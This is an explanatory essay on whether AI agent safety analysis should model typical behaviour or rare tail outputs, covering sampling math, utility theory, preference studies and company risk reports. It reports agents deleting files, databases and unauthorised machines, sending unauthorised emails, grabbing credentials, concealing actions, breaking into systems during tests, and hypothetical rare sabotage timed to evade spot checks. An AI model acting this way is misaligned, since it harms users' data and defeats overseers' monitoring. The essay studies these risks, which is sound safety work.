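# Rare behaviours in AI agents: whether safety analysis should model the typical run or the tail

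## Policies, sampled runs and utility functions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that the text it generates can run commands, edit files or send messages. An agent does not always do the same thing when given the same task. Suppose an engineer has an agent clear old log files off a server a million times, each time from the same starting state and with the same instructions. In almost every run the agent deletes only the old logs, but in a handful it also deletes the customer database.

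The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action or output in each situation. A *sampled run* is one course of action drawn at random from the policy, and the engineer has drawn a million of them. The *typical run* is what the agent does in most sampled runs, here clearing the logs and nothing else. The *tail* consists of the low-probability outputs, in particular the harmful ones.

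Real agents have done similar things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use in which a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The agent could not find those names, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working directories, possibly along with unsaved work. OpenAI described the absolute rate of such behaviour as low. After its release in July 2026, the model also deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) lists whole operational databases among the losses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wiped a developer's profile directory during a routine backup, according to Tom's Hardware's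 *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. These incidents show that such runs occur, but they involved different users and tasks, and nobody reran any of the tasks a million times, so we don't know how often the same agent would do the same thing again from the same starting point.

### How a model produces a run

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. At each step the network reads the text so far and computes one number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

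P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In an agent, some tokens spell out commands. A program executes them and appends the results to the text, and every later token depends on those results. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

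*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that, at any temperature above zero, plain softmax sampling gives every token a nonzero probability, however absurd or destructive the token would be in context. This is because the exponential of any number is greater than zero. Lowering the temperature only makes the small probabilities smaller. If two tokens' logits differ by 10, the likelier one is about 22,000 times as probable as the other at temperature 1. The ratio is about 485 million at temperature 0.5 and about 150 at temperature 2. The randomness disappears only at temperature zero, where the software always takes the likeliest token (*greedy decoding*).

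Most deployed systems sample; *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) describes sampling as the default. Many also truncate: before each draw, they set the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero and rescale the probabilities of the rest. But truncation works one token at a time, and a harmful run need not contain any unlikely tokens. Twenty successive choices at even odds produce a run with a probability of about one in a million, and no truncation rule in ordinary use would exclude any of those choices.

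Greedy decoding gives a poor picture of the policy for a related reason. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times each at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 samples. The 74% may be somewhat high, because an automated judge classified the answers, and even an accurate judge will mislabel some harmless ones when there are so many per request. Such errors are unlikely to explain all of the gap, given its size.

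Rare behaviour can also come from rare inputs, at any temperature. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding throughout and drew prompts at random. In every model they tested, they found rare prompts that set off runaway or endlessly repetitive answers. A deployed system has this tail across prompts as well as a tail across repeated runs of one prompt, the kind seen in the log-clearing agent.

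### Per-query risk and aggregate risk

Write p for the *per-query risk*, the probability that one sampled run on a given input shows the harmful behaviour. Angell and colleagues call this quantity query risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability. A single run is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The *aggregate risk*, the probability of at least one harmful run among the n, is what remains:

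aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the log-clearing agent deletes the database with probability p = 10^-6, and the engineer runs it n = 10^6 times. The expected number of deletions is n × p = 1, but the chance of at least one deletion is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63%. In a footnote on exactly these numbers, Angell and colleagues approximate the aggregate risk by n × p, which treats one expected deletion as a certain one. The approximation works well only when n × p is far below 1. Of many engineers who each ran the job a million times, about 37% would see no deletion, another 37% would see exactly one, and the remaining 26% would see two or more.

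| Runs (p = 10^-6) | Expected harmful runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Real queries differ in risk, so Jones and colleagues calculate the aggregate risk as 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n), where p_i is the risk of query i. A million queries with a risk of 10^-6 each give an aggregate risk of 63%, and so do a thousand queries with a risk of 10^-3 each mixed with 999,000 that carry none. The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If one hidden cause makes many runs fail together, the chance of seeing at least one failure can fall even though the expected number of failures stays the same.

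The table also shows how little a clean test can prove. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A thousand test runs of the log-clearing agent would turn up nothing 999 times out of 1,000. Much larger tests can also miss behaviour this rare. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) regenerated responses to real ChatGPT conversations with models that OpenAI had not yet released. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, thirty times the one-in-a-million rate in the example. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model received roughly half as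 many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence about misbehaviour common enough to raise flags, but a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per task would have appeared in that simulation only about 5% of the time. OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### What a utility function describes

A good deal of theory describes agents by what they pursue and leaves the probabilities of their outputs aside. Its main tool is the *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Because actions often have uncertain results, the theory compares lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, set out the four conditions that John von Neumann and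 Oskar Morgenstern placed on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, then it ranks L at least as high as N.
- *Continuity*: if M falls between L and N in the ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence*: blending the same third lottery into both L and M, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

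By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u (the sum of each outcome's utility weighted by its probability). The function is unique except for its unit and zero point, so doubling every utility or adding five to every utility leaves the preferences the same.

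Suppose that, for the log-clearing agent, a clean job has utility 1 and a lost database has utility 0. The utility of doing nothing is then the probability of a clean job at which the agent is indifferent between doing nothing and a gamble between those two outcomes. If that probability is 99.9%, doing nothing has utility 0.999, and the agent will accept any clean-up procedure with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the database.

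The chance in that gamble comes from the procedure, whereas in the engineer's million runs it comes from the agent's own choosing, which the theorem does not cover. The expected utility of a random mix of options is the weighted average of their utilities, so a mix can never beat the best option in it. An agent that maximises one fixed utility function, and has one best option, therefore takes that option every time. If it deletes the database once in a million runs from the same starting state, there must be some other explanation. The agent may be indifferent between deleting the database and leaving it alone, though that is hard to believe when it leaves it alone 999,999 times. Its sampled reasoning may have taken an unusual course first, so that it was no longer in the same situation when it acted. Or it may sometimes depart from the utility function. One way to model such departures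 is with economists' random utility models, which add noise to the value of each option.

Describing an agent's behaviour with a utility function is also different from claiming that the agent's network represents that function and computes with it. The theorem supports only the description, which can be trivial. For any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation, a function that assigns one point to whatever the agent does and zero to anything else fits its behaviour perfectly but predicts nothing. A utility function is useful when it is much simpler than the behaviour it summarises and still predicts new choices correctly.

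A utility function might summarise the agent's behaviour in some of the GPT-5.6 incidents, but probably not in others. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding tasks largely to overeagerness to finish and to reading users' instructions too permissively. A function with a large weight on finishing the job and a small one on everything else the user owns would describe the virtual-machine case fairly well. In the home-directory cases, The Decoder reports that the model tried to overwrite a variable for a temporary directory and accidentally wiped the user's home directory. This did not help finish any task, and no plausible account of what the agent usually pursues would have predicted it.

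### The most common run, the average and the tail

Arguments about rare behaviour often go wrong because "what the agent normally does" and "what the agent does on average" sound like the same thing. Suppose each clean job saves the engineer's company $10, a lost database costs it $50 million, and the chance of losing the database is one in a million per run. The typical run gains $10. The average run loses about $40, because the risk to the database subtracts $50 from that gain, even though almost no run loses anything. If the database were ten times as valuable, the typical run would still gain $10, but the average run would lose about $490.

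The average can also hide the tail. An agent that saves $5 in every run has practically the same average as one that saves $10 in nearly every run and loses $5 million once in a million. Someone who cares only about expected money has no reason to prefer either agent, but a company that could not survive a $5 million loss has a very good reason to prefer the first. Other measures of risk exist for such cases.

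Published misbehaviour rates are another kind of average. The GPT-5.6 system card forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate OpenAI's harassment policy. This rate covers many different conversations and counts mild and terrible violations equally. Such figures help show whether new models are getting better or worse. Williams and colleagues, whose method produces them, still regard traditional stress tests as crucial for tail risks.

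A typical run is the most common *kind* of run, such as "clears the logs and leaves the database alone", and thousands of different texts can be instances of it. Even the most probable single text may hardly ever appear. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a text whose most likely word has probability 0.45 at every step. After only seven steps, the most likely continuation has a probability of 0.45^7, or about 0.0037, so sampling produces it roughly once in 270 attempts. Similarly, if a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most likely sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, but that sequence turns up only about once in 38,000 tries, and a typical sequence has around ten tails.

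The dispute is over whether one utility function, representing what the agent usually pursues, can describe the danger the agent poses, or whether a safety argument has to limit the probability of harmful outputs across everything the agent might do. Those who would model the typical run argue that serious harm requires sustained pursuit of a goal, which would show in the agent's usual behaviour, and that an isolated lapse is not enough. Those who would bound the tail reply that, with enough runs, a single bad one can do all the damage, so its probability must be limited whatever the agent usually pursues. A third camp would model how the agent's choices or goals vary around the usual one, and use that distribution to estimate how often the agent will do something terrible.

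## The case for modelling the typical run

The argument for judging an agent by its typical run has three premises:

1. A few stable values explain most of what the agent does.
2. Departures from those values are noise that serves no goal.
3. The largest harms need sustained, goal-directed action.

If all three are true, risk depends mainly on the agent's representative utility function, the one that best summarises its choices across runs. An agent whose function gives a catastrophe a low value won't work towards one, and its lapses are too varied to bring one about by accident.

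A made-up example shows the combined effect of premises 2 and 3. Suppose that stealing a company's customer data takes five separate steps, such as finding a password and switching off an alarm. An agent whose utility function gives the theft no value takes each step by accident once in a thousand opportunities. If the accidents are independent, it takes all five with probability (10^-3)^5, or 10^-15, and a billion runs a day for a thousand years would probably not produce a single theft. An agent whose utility function favours the theft, and that completes each step nine times in ten, succeeds in 0.9^5, or 59%, of its attempts. With a gap that large, a safety analyst can sensibly devote nearly all their effort to finding out which kind of agent this is. The gap shrinks drastically if one bad step makes the next more likely, or if a single step is enough, as it was for the log-clearing agent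 and its database.

The approach also yields predictions for untested situations. A count of bad runs covers only the situations in the test, but a utility function ranks outcomes, so it implies a choice wherever those outcomes are available, including in situations too dangerous to stage. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) describes a function that assigns one unit of utility to every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. He notes that one could argue that an agent with this function would try to gather resources and survive, since both lead to more wins.

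### Noise around a fixed preference

To treat rare choices as noise, an analyst needs a model of the noise. The usual one is a random utility model that takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In a Thurstonian model, each outcome o has no single utility. The agent draws a fresh value every time it compares o with something else, and the draws follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o):

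U(o) ~ N(μ(o), σ²(o))

The agent then picks whichever option drew the higher value. If the draws for A and B are independent, the difference between them also follows a normal distribution, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B². The agent chooses A when that difference is positive, which happens with probability

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given number.

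Suppose both options have a variance of 1. If their means are equal, the agent picks each half the time. If A's mean is higher by 1, the agent still picks B in 24% of runs. A lead of 2 cuts that to 8%, and a lead of 4 to about 0.2%. The agent picks B once in a million runs when the lead is about 6.7.

The means are the representative utility function, and the variances cover everything else. In these terms, premise 1 is that the means explain most choices, and premise 2 is that nothing of interest lies behind the variances. The formula does not establish premise 2, because an agent that nearly always had one goal and occasionally had another could produce the same percentages for a given pair of options. The means alone also don't determine how often rare choices occur. If B's mean is 4 below the other option's, doubling both standard deviations raises B's share of the choices from 0.2% to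 8%.

### Measuring a language model's utilities

The most direct evidence for premise 1 comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025), which fitted Thurstonian models to the answers of 18 open and 5 proprietary language models. The strongest of these language models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they repeated each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They also asked again with the two options swapped, because some models tend to favour whichever option comes first or second.

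Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, far too many to ask about individually, so the team asked about a selection and fitted a mean and a variance for each outcome. It then tested whether the fitted utilities predicted the answers to pairs it had held back. A model with no stable ranking would fail this test, because its answer about kayaks and pet parrots would not help predict its answer about kayaks and horses. The utilities predicted thousands of the held-back answers, and accuracy rose steadily with model scale.

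Preference cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, also became rarer. If each choice were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their chances, as expected utility theory requires. This held even when the model had to work out the odds itself. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the weighted average over the individual candidates.

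These rankings were also fairly robust. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted means at different temperatures correlated at above 0.99, so adding randomness to the sampling changed individual answers but hardly changed the order. The order also held when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages or put long software engineering logs before them. We would expect this if premise 1 is true.

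Two further experiments show why a utility function might be useful. In one, the team asked GPT-4o about different numbers of human lives in different countries and fitted a curve to the answers. The curve implied an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although asking the model directly may produce a denial of any such preference. In the other, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on questions outside the training set rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training questions covered only a fraction of the possible pairs, so a general change in the ranking seems a better explanation than memorised answers. But the test pairs came from the same pool of 373 outcomes, which makes this a fairly easy test of generalisation.

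The argument is weak where it moves from stated preferences to behaviour. When the researchers let the models answer freely, for example by naming one painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 36.6% of the time. The largest models did much better than random picks from a long list would, but they still chose a different option in a large minority of cases. These choices were also only answers to questions, which are very different from actions such as deleting a file.

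The study also provides less evidence about rare choices than its headline suggests. Before computing accuracy, the researchers rounded each pair's answers to a hard label, so an option that won nine times out of ten counted the same as one that won every time. If a model made a choice 1% of the time, ten repetitions in each order would reveal it in only about one pair in five. The procedure for selecting pairs also favoured those with similar fitted utilities, which is an efficient way to rank outcomes but leaves the least data on lopsided pairs, where an unusual answer would be most alarming. The result supports premise 1 as a claim about *most* of a model's choices. It would take a separate test to show whether the same means and variances predict the rare ones.

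Some of the apparent noise also came from the order of the options. When neither outcome was clearly preferred, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", regardless of which outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over both orders then gives each outcome about 50%, which looks random even if the model would always give the same answer to the same wording.

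### Would a capable agent have to be coherent?

According to an older argument, sufficiently capable agents will end up with coherent preferences no matter how their developers build them. Bales traces this argument to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, and examines each of its premises.

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. If it starts with an apple, a trader can swap the apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for the original apple. The agent is then three pence poorer, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump. The argument is that developers will put enormous effort into making their systems competent, that a system vulnerable to money pumps is not fully competent, and that advanced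 systems will therefore satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and act as if they maximised expected utility.

Bales finds a fault in every step. First, nobody has found a money pump for violations of continuity. Suppose an agent prefers a clean job to doing nothing, but refuses to start if there is any chance of destroying the database. It violates continuity because no probability of success short of certainty would make it accept the gamble. A trader can get it to pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, a 0.01% risk or a smaller one. But each payment removes a risk, so the agent never faces a guaranteed loss. Avoiding exploitation therefore gives no reason to expect that capable agents will trade off catastrophes against ordinary gains as expected utility theory requires.

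Capable agents also might not avoid every money pump. Company boards survive in highly competitive markets even though majority voting can give a board cyclic preferences when each member's preferences are consistent. A money pump does harm only if somebody finds it, wants to use it and can offer the right trades, and a would-be exploiter can often use fraud or threats instead, which coherence doesn't prevent. Acting as if one maximised expected utility across a detailed picture of the world is also computationally intractable, and developers could spend the same effort on making a system better at something else. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits.

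Even if the argument succeeded, its conclusion could be trivial, because the fruit trader's victim might simply value bananas at noon and carrots at one o'clock. Bales thinks useful predictions require independent evidence about what an AI system is likely to value, and suggests studying current techniques as one way to get it. The preference experiments are an attempt to get such evidence.

The coherence argument still supports a weaker claim, that pressure for competence pushes agents *towards* coherence, most strongly in the situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious danger. This is useful support for premise 1 but much weaker support for premise 2, because training exerts little pressure on very rare lapses. If an agent scores one point for each successful run and nothing for a disastrous one, a one-in-a-million chance of disaster lowers its average score by a millionth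 of a point, which would hardly affect a training process that rewards the average. The coherence argument therefore gives reason to expect a sensible typical run, but it puts almost no constraint on the tail.

### "No dangerous coherent goals" as a safety argument

AI companies already rely on this kind of reasoning. Anthropic's risk reports depend partly on a claim about what its models consistently pursue, although the company does not fit a utility function to them before release. In the first report, a pilot study of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was "moderately confident" that the model "does not have consistent, coherent dangerous goals". Anthropic rated what it calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, as very low but not completely negligible.

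The evidence came from an audit of the model's behaviour before release and from monitoring, including automated checks on how staff used it for coding. A model with bad goals might hide them, so Anthropic also asked whether deception could have distorted this evidence. It considered trials on "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned, to see whether an audit catches them), the model's limited ability to reason subtly about being tested, its behaviour after deployment, and possible contamination of the test data. Besides the claim about the model's goals, the case also relied on claims that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes and that it could not reliably cover its tracks.

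In the pilot, Anthropic made an explicit exception for rare misbehaviour, adding directly under its claim about goals that the model "may still take clearly-misaligned actions in rare isolated contexts". It found strong reassurance against harms that require long, reliable execution without detection, but less against harms that could result from one-off actions. This applies premise 3 and states its limits. Of the nine routes to catastrophe in the report, Anthropic was least able to rule out a deliberate leak of the company's secrets. Its concern was limited because such a leak is the route furthest from direct catastrophic harm.

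Rare misbehaviour can be strategic. One of the pilot's capability tests measured whether a model could commit blatant sabotage rarely enough to slip past spot checks, but often enough that it would probably happen at least once over a full deployment. A model that did this well would look harmless in nearly every sampled run, even though its few bad runs were deliberate. Opus 4 did extremely poorly in the conditions most like real deployment with intermittent monitoring, so it was reasonable to treat that model's rare misbehaviour as something other than strategy. The justification was Opus 4's lack of skill, and later models may be more skilled.

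The next report, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. One section is headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". Context-dependent misalignment is misbehaviour that appears only under particular conditions. Anthropic's broader *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, uses the same heading. To support the claim in this heading, Anthropic cited its experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty researchers have in producing coherently or subtly misaligned models even when they try. The rating stayed at very low but not negligible.

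NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks and aggressively acquired authentication tokens in internal use. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the model trying to complete its objective by any available means, and thought prompting could correct it.

That explanation attributes the bad runs to the model's usual aim of finishing the task, which led to unwelcome behaviour in some situations. This supports premise 1, because the same aim explains both the ordinary runs and the bad ones. But it gives up premise 2 for these cases, which makes the argument somewhat less reassuring. Random slips seldom produce five steps that fit together, but an agent that will do almost anything to finish a task can take all five if the task requires them.

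### What METR's reviewers doubted

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments with access to unpublished material. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the claim that Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very low risk. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), both METR and an internal Anthropic team endorsed the assessed level of risk but raised doubts about some of the reasoning and evidence behind it.

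METR reviewed two successive drafts of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk was low and found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in places. METR's most important reservation was about the alignment assessment. If a model can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, and the evaluations could miss misaligned reasoning.

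This objection is different from the problem of small samples. A big enough test will find misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs regardless of the setting, but adding a million test runs will not reveal misbehaviour that occurs only when nothing suggests a test. A utility function inferred from those runs will describe only the agent's typical run under test conditions. METR's reservation therefore applies to premise 1 as much as to any claim about the tail.

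### How the rating changed

In April 2026 Anthropic published a risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model. Anthropic still rated the risk very low, but higher than for its earlier models. Mythos Preview had taken misaligned actions while trying to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions of it had in rare cases tried to conceal what they had done. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that nearly all the severe incidents involved those earlier versions, but that such reckless behaviour was not "completely absent" from the final one.

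Concealment is harder to dismiss as noise than an unauthorised email, since hiding an action only makes sense if someone might object to it. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. It argued that its assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model, which Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, disputes. Anthropic also relied less than before on the good record of older models. The jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was so large that the company gave this continuity "less overall weight", according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. In the update, Anthropic also considered whether misalignment might spread between instances of a model during deployment, a possibility that a fixed utility function leaves out. According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address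 deployment-time spread of misalignment*, no other company risk report had discussed this for a particular model.

Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic thought its detailed arguments still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

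The August report also changed what Anthropic was trying to estimate. According to Mowshowitz, it defines misalignment as a property of a specific computation a model performs in a given context, and risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from all such computations after safeguards. This is a sum over everything the models might do, which is close to what advocates of bounding the tail want. Anthropic does not calculate the sum, but instead argues about categories of misalignment, which again separate typical from rare behaviour. "Pervasive" misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, so training or evaluation should reveal it, and Anthropic considers an unknown, severe case of it very unlikely. Unknown context-dependent misalignment arises under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic also expects little harm from this kind, but is less confident.

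Mowshowitz finds the evidence for this second judgement thin and mostly an appeal to experience. He also doubts that the line between the two categories separates the dangerous cases from the others, because the relevant context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Such behaviour would count as context-dependent but be typical of deployment. Anthropic also argues that a model could hardly succeed at sabotage even once without thinking about it often enough for someone to catch it. This argument relies on premise 3 and on the company noticing what its models do. The threat model excludes accidents such as sloppy code and honest mistakes, so an agent that wiped a home directory through a mishandled variable would not add to the measured risk.

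Anthropic's own tests give some reason to doubt that it would notice exceptions to typical behaviour. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and an outside contractor's misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. Mowshowitz reports that models had this unintended access on 141,006 occasions, and that Anthropic found the three break-ins only in a later review of its records. The rate of about one in 47,000 doesn't indicate the risk of any single task, because the tasks differed. The models may well have broken in because they were trying to solve the exercise, an ordinary aim, in an environment that was set up wrongly. But nobody had used that aim to predict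 the break-ins, and the monitoring meant to catch exceptions missed all three.

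## The case for bounding the tail

Three break-ins in 141,006 occasions would barely change a description of what a model usually does. People who want to bound the tail think such a description leaves out what matters most, because some failures are so bad that even one is unacceptable.

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2019) defines a catastrophe as an event that we would not accept even once. Christiano worries that a powerful system could do irreversible damage very quickly when it fails. If so, good average performance on the training data is not enough, and the system must also avoid failing too badly when its inputs change or when an improbable run comes up. He therefore scores a system on both the probability of a catastrophe and the reward it earns if there isn't one, so a system that causes a catastrophe has failed however much reward it earned.

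Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wondered in the comments whether this was necessary. He suggested that it might be enough to build a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts human correction, since even a fairly weak one would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice. Wei Dai replied that an agent could look corrigible on all its training data and still do something malign after deployment, and Shah accepted the point. Shah's suggestion was close to the argument for modelling the typical run, and Dai's reply is the main reason people give for modelling the tail as well.

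### The engineering assistant

The toy case in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is a powerful AI engineering assistant, M. Someone gives it a project description x, and it suggests an action M(x). Its developers want help with all sorts of projects, but they never want it to suggest something that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. They have a catastrophe detector C, which outputs 1 if it judges that an action would lead to such harm and 0 otherwise. They can afford to use C during training, but not to check every suggestion afterwards. They want to know

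P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

where D is a distribution of project descriptions.

The usual way to reduce this probability is adversarial training. A red team looks for descriptions that lead the assistant to make catastrophic suggestions, and the developers train the assistant until those descriptions no longer do. This can fall short because ordinary users may happen to enter inputs the red team never tried, and hostile users may search harder than the red team did. An intelligent assistant may also avoid catastrophic suggestions whenever it suspects it is in training.

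The Center proposes to treat the red team as a random process for producing inputs, and to estimate how likely that process is to succeed even if it has never succeeded. Suppose the assistant is deceptive and behaves well until it is confident that the harm would be real. It may be extremely good at recognising tests, but it will presumably mistake some for the real thing, perhaps one test input in a trillion. No red team would find that input. A good enough estimate of the probability of a catastrophic suggestion would still distinguish the deceptive assistant from a benign one, for which the probability should be far lower. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, provided that the gap between the two assistants was much larger than that.

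The benign assistant should be less likely to take a catastrophic action because, according to the Center, such actions are too complex for a system to take by chance. Advocates of modelling the typical run rely on almost the same claim, that the largest harms need sustained, goal-directed action, but they expect the goal to show in the agent's ordinary runs. The Center thinks a capable system might keep its goal out of nearly all the runs that anyone examines, in which case the tail may be the only place to find it.

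### Is one output ever enough?

The argument depends on some single outputs being catastrophic, but Christiano and the Center don't quite agree on which ones are. One of Christiano's examples is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The Center considers a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian undesirable but not catastrophic, and its example of a catastrophe is the destruction of all life on Earth. There is plenty of evidence that one output can do small-scale harm, since an agent can delete a database with a single command, but the evidence for larger-scale harm is mostly hypothetical. A suggestion to build a doomsday device harms nobody until people act on it, and they would have many chances to notice what they were building.

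The assumption is more plausible if an "output" can be a whole run, including every command and its results. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Center's work, Jacob Hilton (2025) agreed with a listener that analysing single responses would not be enough in practice. The analysis would have to cover long runs in which the model calls other programs, which he thought sounded "scarily ambitious".

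Average performance is enough if no small number of decisions can do serious damage, and Christiano's *low stakes alignment* works out the conditions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the overall outcome, T the number of decisions, and k the number the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. Under idealised conditions, a system that keeps learning from a good training objective falls short of a perfectly aligned one by an amount that grows no faster than ρk√T.

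Suppose an agent makes 100 million decisions, each of which can change the outcome by at most 1 unit, and retraining it takes as long as 100 decisions. Leaving out a constant factor, the shortfall is at most 1 × 100 × 10,000, or a million units, which is 1% of the 100 million at stake. If a single decision could lose all 100 million, the formula would allow a shortfall of 10^14 units, a million times more than there is to lose, so it would guarantee nothing. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, though Christiano thinks something similar probably holds for neural networks too. He also warns that a low-stakes world could still deteriorate through many small steps that people don't understand. Fixing that would take a better training objective, and limiting rare outputs would do little to help.

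### What training on averages leaves alone

The second assumption is that training for good average performance barely constrains the tail. Even an enormous penalty for a catastrophe may have no effect, because it changes the model only if the catastrophe occurs during training. Suppose a harmful output has a probability of one in a billion per run, and developers attach a penalty of ten billion points to it. The expected penalty is ten points per run, which ought to dominate training. But if training consists of ten million runs, there is a 99% chance that the output never occurs.

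This doesn't prove that training leaves the harmful output as likely as before. Neural networks generalise, so a model that learns not to delete small files without permission may also become less likely to delete a database, but developers have no guarantee that this will happen. Angell and colleagues say that advances in alignment have made harmful outputs much less likely, but they still consider accurate estimates of the rare ones critical for safety evaluations.

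Some researchers have tried to train models on more than their average behaviour. Companies commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people prefer. A variant called Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harm separately, and maximises helpfulness while keeping the *expected* harm below a limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that this limit guarantees nothing about the tail. Their method lowers the whole distribution of harm, so that, ideally, the trained model is no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. Models trained this way gave less harmful answers than models trained with Safe RLHF and were about as helpful. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a related approach, which maximises the average reward of the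 worst fraction of a model's responses to each prompt.

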